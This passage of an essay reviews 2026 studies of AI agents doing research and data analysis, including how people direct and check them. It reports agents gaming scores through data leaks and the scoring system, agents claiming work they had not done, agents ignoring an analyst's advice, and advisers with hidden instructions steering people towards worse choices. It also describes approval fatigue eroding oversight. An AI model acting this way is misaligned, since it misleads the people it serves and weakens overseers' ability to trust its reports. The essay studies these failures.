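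The researcher's question was general enough for Karpathy to include in the brief, for example by telling the agent to stop after every 20 experiments and list what it hasn't tried. That might provide some of the benefit of having a person steer during the session, if the agent followed the instruction. Prime Intellect's agents did not always follow theirs.

### Nine agents and an alignment problem

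In April 2026, Anthropic gave agents more freedom than Karpathy had given his. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This AI safety problem resembles the one people face when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

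PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and *s* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns with the weak teacher's help. If *w* is 60 per cent and *c* is 80 per cent, a method that brings *s* to 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75.

People chose this problem, the two models, the data and the measure. They supplied some existing methods as a baseline and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, interpreted the results and shared their findings on a forum.

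Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the main task, which was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they had more working time and could invent new methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents were partly fitting their methods to the test, since they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

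Tests on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

When the agents' work was applied to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The summary says this test used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report shows that it used a good but lower-scoring one, with a PGR of 0.78 on the main task. Whether the best method would have transferred is therefore still unknown. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they set the test up poorly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the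 models and data used to develop them.

Some agents raised their scores without making progress on the problem, either by finding patterns in the data that gave away the answers or by using the scoring system to learn them. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers had tried to make the tasks resistant to such tricks but had predicted none of the ones agents used, and agents found new ones after each repair. A person has to inspect the agents' methods as well as their scores, because a loop that selects for higher scores will select a trick as readily as a discovery.

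Without the vague starting directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas and made much slower progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. More detailed guidance hurt performance. In early trials, agents with a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents without one because they couldn't stop to run a quick test of a doubtful assumption. Agents that started from a list of specific ideas also did worse, since many ideas that sounded good failed in practice.

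This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that a strict requirement produced the best result. But that requirement specified where the agent should get ideas and left it free to choose among them, much like Karpathy's pointer to modded-nanogpt and the vague directions here. On this limited evidence, a brief works better when it gives the agent more ideas to draw on than when it fixes the order of work.

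### Investigations without a score to follow

In all these loops, the agent could use a number to judge whether it was making progress. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, tested agents without such a number. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, placed agents in five simulated worlds, each governed by about five invented laws. The agents chose their own hypotheses, ran experiments with simulated instruments, and stopped when they believed they had found every law or after 24 hours.

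GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three of the five laws in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. These figures are the best of three runs, and agents lost no marks for claiming laws that didn't exist, so the figures probably overstate what a user would get from a single run. They are still clearly better than the results of models from six months earlier.

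Anthropic reports higher figures for its own engineers in the essay that also describes the next-step test. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of the company's most open-ended Claude Code sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these sessions, the engineer had no clear specification and wasn't sure what the answer would look like. In one, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. The engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a job that would normally take two or three days.

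Another Claude model counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and the user didn't have to correct it. A single correction therefore counts against the agent, but an agent that chose the wrong reading of a request without saying so could still pass if the user didn't notice. Anthropic also notes that changes in the kind of work people bring can move the success rate in the short term, so some of the rise could reflect a different mix of tasks, although 50 points is a lot to explain that way.

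The work is open-ended mostly in how the agent reaches the answer, because the engineers still set the goal. The engineer with the crashing jobs could also tell the problem was solved when the jobs stopped crashing. The retailer has no such test for a report that blames slow delivery. If it accepted the report without a correction, the session could count as a success even if the explanation was false.

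## How people supply direction and what it adds

Most people who work with agents direct the work as it goes along, rather than writing a complete brief and leaving. In the Claude Code sessions studied in Anthropic's June 2026 report, users typically sent about four messages, and each one set off around ten actions by the agent.

Messages are only one way to direct an agent. The retailer's manager can state the problem in an opening request, and the company can store its definition of a repeat purchase where every agent will read it. The manager can change the agent's plan before the work starts, or interrupt when the agent excludes guest checkouts. Someone can also tell the agent something that isn't in the database, for example that the web team redesigned the checkout page in March.

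### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's study covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, labelled each one as planning or execution, and credited it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

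The model could assign credit only from what appeared in the transcript. If Claude proposes an approach and the user types "yes", either could reasonably get credit for the decision. If a user asks for a regression, the transcript doesn't show whether the idea came from a colleague or another chatbot. An analytic choice inside a database query, such as leaving out guest checkouts, may not be listed. The labels are also hard to check. They matched a stronger model's in most sessions, but Anthropic cautions that even people might not label many of these long, complicated sessions reliably enough to provide a standard to check against.

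The 70 per cent figure shows who made the planning decisions, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have made them. A user who begins by asking for a model of repeat purchases within 90 days has set the target before Claude can suggest one. People may also keep such decisions because they care about them. Some users did hand over the planning, and in sessions where Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per message, compared with about eight when the user controlled the execution. Testing whether Claude plans worse than people do would require giving it the same tasks with and without a person's plan and comparing the results.

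Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating doesn't depend on programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task.

Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counts as a verified success if a model that read the transcript classified the user's aim as achieved and the session contains hard evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison adjusts for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software job.

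The gap probably still overstates the benefit of expertise, because the two ratings share some evidence. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests also help verify that the session succeeded. By the looser standard of at least partial success, novices succeeded in 77 per cent of sessions and everyone else in 91 to 92 per cent. The difference was clearer in sessions that ran into trouble. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of these without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7 per cent. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs.

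Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists about their use of AI, conducted in February and March 2026. Although 81 per cent had used AI in research, only 20 per cent regularly used a coding agent. Of these regular users, 97 per cent used AI to write code for analysing data. The next most common use was editing prose, followed by asking for advice on methods and for background on earlier research. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered them access to Claude. The survey asked only about tasks, so it can't show who made the analytic choices in the code.

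### Storing context for every request

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how a company can supply direction before anyone asks a question. More than 3,500 employees use OpenAI's data platform, which holds 70,000 datasets. Many of the tables look alike, and one employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out which to use, because only some include logged-out users. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 in January 2026, draws on six layers of context.

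| Layer | What the agent draws on | Error this helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names, links between tables and past queries | Joining the wrong tables |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions of tables and columns, with known caveats | Misreading what a column means |
| Codex enrichment | The code that produces each table | Confusing similar tables, such as one that covers only first-party ChatGPT traffic |
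| Institutional knowledge | Messages and documents about launches, faults, code names and official metrics | Using the wrong definition, or mistaking a recording fault for a real change |
| Memory | Corrections saved from earlier conversations | Repeating a mistake that someone has already corrected |
| Runtime context | Live queries to the database | Relying on a missing or outdated description |

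The institutional layer helps the agent recognize when a fault in the records looks like a real change. When an OpenAI employee asked why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had fallen in December, the agent replied that a logging fault had begun on 13 November and caused an undercount. A similar fault could mislead the retailer's agent. If the checkout page had stopped linking orders to accounts, the agent might not be able to tell from the sales database alone, but it could find out from the web team's messages.

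Memory lets one person's correction guide later work. The agent once needed an exact piece of text to select the users in a particular experiment, and it couldn't infer that text from the data. Once someone had supplied it, the agent could save and reuse it. The agent's users approve what it saves and can edit it, and a memory can apply to one person or to everyone. A shared memory could also spread a mistaken correction, so someone has to maintain it.

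Xu and colleagues write that these layers reduce errors "dramatically", but they don't give accuracy figures with and without them. In one example, a question about daily users took 82 seconds with memory, while the agent without memory was still working after 22 minutes.

*UniDataAgent* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested an agent on real business questions. The agent answered 95.0 per cent of them correctly when it used an ontology, a structured record of a company's concepts, metric definitions and the data behind them, and 72.5 per cent when it searched ordinary documents. Both versions had company information, so how a company stores its definitions seems to matter too.

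Stored context has helped much less in programming. Many software projects include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the code and the project's conventions for agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that such files didn't generally raise the share of tasks that agents completed, and increased the cost by over 20 per cent. The agents followed the instructions in the files, but general overviews of the code didn't help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result from 288 runs with Claude and Codex. The agents in those runs failed because they couldn't write the code correctly, and knowing more about the project didn't fix that.

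A likely reason for the difference is that a coding agent can learn how a project works by reading neighbouring files and running the tests. But a sales database doesn't show whether the company counts a second order within 90 days or within a year. Stored context is most useful when it contains information the agent can't work out.

Human direction can also be too detailed. Xu and colleagues found that highly prescriptive instructions often led their agent to take the wrong approach, and that it did better when given a goal and left to choose how to reach it. Anthropic's agents for the weak-to-strong problem also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

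### Approving a plan

Stored definitions can't settle everything in a new request, so many coding agents offer to write a plan for the user to approve or change. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint* and found that they put more effort into planning when a task was large, unfamiliar or risky. But six said they skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them. Some important constraints also existed only "in someone's head", so the agent couldn't include them in its plan.

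Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make plans easier to direct. It separates the agent's assumptions from its decisions, marks which assumptions have evidence, and lists the checks that will show whether each stage worked. The user can comment on or reject any item. In a test, 16 developers each planned two new features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

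Waypoint's layout changed what people asked for. With Waypoint, they made 20 requests about tests or evidence and corrected or added to the software's required behaviour 15 times, compared with 6 and 7 times with ordinary plans. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 minutes without it.

The agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help, and every result passed every test. Another 16 versions that agents built without a plan also passed every test. The requests were clear and the tests covered only the requested features, so in this case agents didn't need a person's plan to do the basic job.

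Reviewers added preferences that the tests didn't measure. For example, one participant wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the time remaining displayed, and the agent built this. Agents followed 31 of the 33 traceable requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 in the ordinary plans. Most of the missed requests in the ordinary plans were for tests or final checks that the agent never carried out. Agents using Waypoint are also told to record evidence for each check as they work, so a clearer plan may not be the main cause of the difference.

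### Correcting the agent during the work

People give much of their direction after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In data up to September 2026, Claude Code users pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, while Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3 per cent.

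A language model identified the pushback, which includes corrections, rejections and reports that something had failed. Some of these messages, such as one saying that a button doesn't work, report a bug without giving new direction, so the 46 per cent figure overstates how often people had to explain what they wanted. Despite the frequent corrections, the model gave 87.5 per cent of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. The most common type of user kept a stable goal and corrected the details. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all of the code they kept, so they were still directing the work when they handed over the writing.

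People may intervene differently as they gain experience with an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarizes a separate Anthropic study, reports that experienced users were more willing to let the agent act without approving each step but also interrupted it more often.

Correction works only if the agent uses it. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 prediction tasks from notebooks that analysts had published on Kaggle, a data-science website. A language model played the analyst and gave the agent instructions over several rounds, including how to construct a variable. The agent succeeded if its predictions scored at least as well as the original notebook's.

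Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks, and the other three models on 4 to 24 per cent. The agents failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to rush ahead. In one task, it dismissed the simulated analyst's advice to process two groups of text features separately before combining them, and submitted results from an earlier model. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept restating its plan and asking for approval, and sometimes used up all 30 rounds. It averaged 18 turns per task, compared with 5 for Claude. Some agents also reported work they hadn't done, such as tuning settings they had simply picked.

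These models are long out of date, and with only 25 tasks, each task is worth four percentage points. The measure is also indirect, because an agent could follow every instruction and narrowly miss the notebook's score, or ignore the analyst and beat it. The kinds of failure are therefore more informative than the percentages. An agent can miss the analyst's knowledge by never pausing, or waste the analyst's time by always pausing.

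One response is to vary how often the agent pauses for input. Posit, which makes data-analysis software, designed its agent to give shorter responses and ask for more input during exploratory analysis, and to work more independently on coding tasks with clear goals. Like Liu and colleagues, Posit's developers think mistakes are harder to notice in an analysis than in software.

### What domain knowledge adds

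The most direct evidence on the value of human direction in data analysis comes from a competition described in *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026). The competition had 17 prediction challenges in six industries, including insurance, healthcare and retail banking. The organisers invented the data and hid some of the useful information outside the main table, in photographs, documents or other files, so a standard model trained only on the main table would do poorly. Over ten days in October 2025, 80 people in 29 teams took part, using any AI tools they liked.

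The organisers later ran three agents on the same challenges without human help. All three used Claude Opus 4.7. To place them among the teams, the organisers gave each entry a score for every challenge,

*q* = (*n* + 1 − *r*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of entries for that challenge and *r* is the entry's rank. Among 20 entries, the winner scores 1 and the fifth-placed entry scores 0.8. The overall result averages the scores within each industry and then across the six industries, with zero for any challenge a team didn't enter.

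| Entry | Overall score | Rank among the 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best human team | 0.860 | 1 |
| MorphMind | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code | 0.458 | 10 |
| Julius AI | 0.382 | 11 |
| Median human team | 0.156 | – |

The agents scored higher than most teams but well below the best. Their ranks are hard to interpret because missing entries counted as zero. A team that won every challenge in one industry and entered no others would score only 0.17, just above the median. The agents attempted every challenge, so they may have outranked some teams by entering more challenges rather than by being more skilled.

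The gap at the top is also hard to attribute to human judgment. A team of up to four people had ten days and 100 submissions per challenge, while an agent had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours in all. More time might have helped the agents, although agents can also spend extra time adjusting the same method, as many did in the data-selection experiment. But the agents had the advantage of a newer model than any available to the teams during the competition.

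Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. Their results support only a narrower claim, that the best teams outperformed these agents under a short time limit. No group in the competition worked without AI, so the results can't show how much the tools added to what people could do alone.

The teams' reports describe what members thought they contributed. Members diagnosed why a model was failing before asking the AI to fix it. They rejected the AI's complicated features after finding that these lowered their scores. Some chose a model with a slightly worse validation score because they suspected that the best one was fitted too closely to the data. Several teams started with fully autonomous agents but gave them up, and one cited the cost and the amount of prompting the agents needed.

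Participants also brought in knowledge of the subject. In healthcare, they compared patients' vital signs with normal medical ranges and built measures of how stable the signs were over time. Luo and colleagues say that such features can't be inferred from the data alone. But textbooks list normal ranges for blood pressure, and a language model's training data almost certainly included them. In such cases, the person may have contributed only the realisation that the ranges mattered. Similarly, the newer models in Zhang and Coston's study nearly always wrote suitable code once the prompt had explained the setting in ordinary language.

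These accounts come from the participants, and nobody removed one kind of contribution to measure how far the score fell. They are better evidence of what good teams did than of which parts of that work made them win.

### Giving experts something they can correct

A domain expert can supply knowledge only if the agent's work shows where it is needed. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) argues that tools that go straight from a request to a result make it hard for people to reformulate a problem. Experts see hundreds of lines of code and a good score, but not the choices they would object to. Sivaraman and colleagues helped build two medical systems that show some of those choices along the way in a form clinicians can read.

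HACHI predicts traumatic brain injury from emergency doctors' notes. A language model proposes simple questions about each patient, such as whether they recently had surgery, and answers them from the notes. A basic statistical model then makes predictions from the answers. Clinicians can see the questions, the answers and each question's weight.

In an early version, "brain bleed" was a powerful predictor. The model was supposed to predict which patients needed a diagnostic test, and the team realised that this information became available only after the test. They removed the affected cases and started again. In the next version, some questions measured how doctors wrote their notes. For example, a note can mention the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, even when the patient's score is normal. The team then restricted how the model could phrase its questions.

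Later, they found that the predictions were much more accurate at one hospital campus (ROC-AUC 0.93) than at another (0.71), so they changed the training objective to make the results fairer across the two. Each round of review took one or two hours. An agent might have caught the first two problems, since both are known kinds of error, but how much accuracy to trade for fairness between hospitals depends on what the hospitals value.

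The other system, Tempo, helps people extract events from health records. Its assistant translates a request into a short, readable query language instead of SQL, so a clinician can check how the system defines events and groups them over time. This readability also seems to have helped the AI, since language models in the developers' tests were 2.5 times as likely to write a correct query in Tempo's language as in SQL.

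Sivaraman and colleagues are reflecting on their own systems and had no comparison group, so they can't say how much the reviews improved the results. They also point out that readable steps don't reveal what an agent has left out. Tempo's assistant may extract some of the relevant fields and overlook others, and a clinician who reads the query sees only the fields it includes. Similarly, the retailer's manager could read the agent's definition of a repeat purchase and correct it if it was wrong, but couldn't tell from it that the agent never looked at the records of guest checkouts.

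## How well people check what agents decide

The retailer's manager now has a two-page report attributing the loss of customers to slow delivery, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. The code could contain an error, such as a query that counts some orders twice. The method could be unsuitable, for example if the regions with slow deliveries were losing customers before the delays began. Or the agent could have studied the wrong question, if customers are still coming back and only the records have changed.

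Tests help mainly with the code. A test runs the code on an example with a known answer. If four customers place a first order and two of them order again within 90 days, the code should report a repeat-order rate of 50 per cent. Agents can do much of this checking themselves. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* describes 40 statistical tasks given to six models. The models succeeded 84 per cent of the time when they only wrote the code, and 97 per cent when they could also run it, revise it and decide when to stop.

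The method has no such answer key, because nobody knows in advance how many customers left because of slow deliveries. An analyst can invent data with a known effect and see whether the method recovers it, but the invented data will reflect the analyst's assumptions about how customers behave. A test can also build in the choice that needs checking. If the agent has decided to drop guest checkouts, it may write a test that expects them to be missing, and the test will pass. The code is even less help in judging whether the agent asked the right question, since that depends on what the retailer wants to decide and on events outside the database.

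Skill seems to help people notice when an agent has chosen an unsuitable method. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegating caused the invalid solutions.

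An expert checking an invalid solution has a fault to find. If the agent instead chose between two sound methods, there is no fault, and the expert has to notice that the agent made a choice.

### A trial with randomly assigned preferences

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this by asking 50 practitioners of causal inference (the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences) to complete an analysis with an agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8.

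Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service. The board would expand the service if it raised farms' productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. Participants had to produce an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. They faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists these decisions along with the final recommendation.

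| Decision | Options | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Whether productivity means output from the land or value for money |
| Comparison | Difference-in-differences, or a direct comparison adjusted for differences between farms | Which assumption about enrolled and other farms is more believable |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Whether the board wants to know what the service has done or what it would do for everyone |
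| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | Whether large farms should count for more |
| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | Whether the evidence justifies the service |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips. Without the flips, the researchers couldn't have told whether an analyst who agreed with the agent had been influenced by it or would have made the same choice anyway.

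Participants chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. These figures describe the same effect: if the agent's preference determines 72 per cent of decisions and has no effect on the other 28 per cent, half of that 28 per cent will match the agent's option by chance, and 72 + 14 = 86.

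Participants who had taken a side first switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. This result probably rests on only a few dozen decisions, because participants seldom took a side first. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant did in 77 per cent of decisions. In 39 per cent of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

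Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably predict who would resist the agent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The sample of 50 is too small to rule out modest differences. The result is compatible with the experts' better performance on the hiring test, where they had real faults to look for.

The agent's preference had a smaller measured effect on the final recommendation, at 17 percentage points, and this was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). With so few participants, the true effect could be anything from about zero to about 35 points. There was also no significant evidence that the agent led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate (23 points, *p* = 0.110).

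The agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service from the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), another Chinese report, each choice could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was 3 to 4 per cent. An analyst who had accepted the agent's choices of outcome, comparison, farms and weights had therefore largely settled the recommendation, even if the agent's opinion of the service itself had no effect.

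### How participants explained their choices

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. No participant suspected that someone had assigned the agent a position. Participants who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

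People who accept a good reason will naturally repeat it later, and when asked why they chose a method, they may not think to say who suggested it. Repeating an argument therefore doesn't prove thoughtless deferral. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. But the board reading these explanations couldn't tell either, and would probably take a fluent justification from a qualified analyst as a sign of independent judgment.

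People gave similarly unreliable accounts of their own reasoning before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listing prices shown to estate agents valuing homes. The altered prices influenced the estate agents as strongly as they influenced undergraduates, but the students admitted it while the estate agents largely denied it. Turner concludes from the Anthropic trial that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully reveal its influence.

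### The analysts who worked without an agent

Eleven other analysts did the same task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of their analyses (six of 11) contained serious errors of method or code, compared with 6 per cent (three of 50) of those done with the agent. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65.

Chance would rarely produce such a large difference in errors, but this comparison wasn't randomized. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI. Analysts who avoid agents may differ from those who use them in skill, habits or interest in the task, and any of these could affect both errors and speed. The coin flips determined only what the agent favoured. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that an agent's preferences change experts' decisions, but only weak evidence that an agent makes their work better.

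An agent could still plausibly help, because models improve a lot when they can run and revise their own code. The retailer's manager could therefore face a trade-off, where an analyst with an agent makes fewer mistakes but leaves more of the decisions to the agent.

### Whether deferral does any harm

Several features of the trial could have made people defer more than they would at work. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. No real farm would lose its advisers if participants chose badly. A real analyst could also have asked the board what it meant by productivity, which would have settled the choice of outcome without the agent's advice.

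The team publicly registered its analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, but it works less well once some results exist. The delay matters little for the main finding, because almost any reasonable analysis of randomly assigned preferences would detect a 72-point gap. It matters more for results near the threshold of significance, such as the one for the final recommendation, but the team reported that result as not significant.

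A more basic objection is that deferring to an agent does little harm when both options are defensible. If they are equally good, a coin flip would do. An analyst with no view on how to weight farms might sensibly accept a reasoned suggestion and use the time saved to check the data.

But an option that is defensible in general can be a poor fit for a particular client. A board deciding whether to offer the service to every member has good reason to want an estimate for the full membership. An estimate for enrolled farms measures what the service has done so far. The analyst is supposed to notice this difference, but in the trial the coin flip often determined which estimate was used.

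The objection also covers only one analysis at a time. In the trial, coin flips determined which advice each participant got, so the agent's influence was spread evenly between the options. In ordinary use, everyone using the same model may get the same advice. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If people follow such an agent 86 per cent of the time on each of four independent decisions, about 55 per cent of them will make all four of its choices, compared with 6 per cent if each choice were a coin flip. Ten companies could then reach the same conclusion and treat their agreement as confirmation, although they had more or less repeated one analysis. The researchers call this a false consensus and warn that it could weaken independent checks on the safety of AI itself.

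The analysis a model prefers may not be defensible either. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same medical evidence of harm under different labels. They always concluded that the exposure raised the risk of disease when it was labelled alcohol, but did so 88 percentage points less often when it was labelled as something they didn't expect to be harmful. The agents could choose whether to adjust for things measured after the exposure, such as medication use. If an exposure makes people ill and they take medicine for it, adjusting for the medicine can hide the harm. Telling the agents to estimate the total causal effect reduced the gap to 72 points, and also telling them which variables were measured after the exposure reduced it to 54. Even with these instructions, an analyst who deferred to one of these agents could have accepted a wrong answer.

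People can also trust an adviser that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times, yet more than three quarters of their users called them helpful. The choices were hypothetical consumer and personal ones, and the users weren't experts, so the effect may differ in size for data analysis. But users' satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent's advice was sound.

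### Whether agents erode the skills that oversight needs

In the Anthropic trial, each person used the agent for about an hour. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) consider the effects of using agents over months. They argue that this use weakens the abilities people need to supervise agents, and that current designs make the problem worse.

Their argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the routine work, its operator gets less practice and pays less attention. The operator has to step in only when something unusual happens, which is when skill and awareness matter most. An analyst who no longer writes queries may eventually become slower to notice that one leaves out guest checkouts.

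Agents make checking harder because users have to supervise them while pursuing a goal, and because agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Agents also tend to propose a decision before the user has formed a view, which makes the user more likely to agree. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, or assuming code was correct because it passed its tests.

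Agents that repeatedly ask for permission can also cause approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it. If seven in every hundred requests were harmful, a user who refused only those would have the same approval rate as one who refused seven at random. Telling them apart would require knowing which requests were harmful, or measuring whether users spend longer on the risky ones. The prompts also cover actions, such as running a script or editing a file, so a user could read every one closely and never be asked about analytical choices such as how to weight farms.

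Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop that could develop, though they don't show that it has happened. Developers often judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour agents that produce them, and users will then have even less reason to look closely.

Their evidence that skills decline is suggestive. It includes studies of automation in other fields, reports from programmers who find supervision dull, and early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. The Transmitter describes a related study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer aid. The six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers with the aid. This result comes from very few people and measures their performance while using the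 tool, so it does not show whether they had lost skill. A better test would assign some analysts to use agents for several months and others to work without them, then have both groups check the same flawed analyses unaided.

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, so they may have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to keep up with a plan already in progress. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

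### Recording a view first and hearing both sides

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that users write down their own view before they see the agent's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever answer comes first. The Anthropic trial suggests it won't be enough by itself. Based on the trial's figures, participants who had taken a side appear to have finished on the agent's side about three quarters of the time, including cases where it had agreed with them. But these participants just happened to volunteer a view, and one deliberately written down might be harder to abandon.

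A written view would at least make the change visible. If the manager had written that guest checkouts should count, and the final report left them out, a colleague could ask what changed the manager's mind. But someone with no view would have to guess, and could then become attached to the guess.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest that agents present the best case for each option. This addresses the most obvious fault in the trial, which was that the agent argued for only one option. Nobody has tested this in the same setting, but people who saw several analyses in the *Agentic Path Maps* experiment were less influenced by extreme results. Turner thinks a carefully written instruction file could get an agent to point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. An agent with a strong preference might still argue one side better than the other, so a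 user could ask a different company's model to make the opposing case.

These measures take time, and users may not welcome them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that don't discourage overreliance. A company might require the measures only for choices that could change its decision. If the retailer would speed up deliveries whether or not guest checkouts count, nobody needs to spend ten minutes on the arguments for including or excluding them.

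### Independent reanalysis

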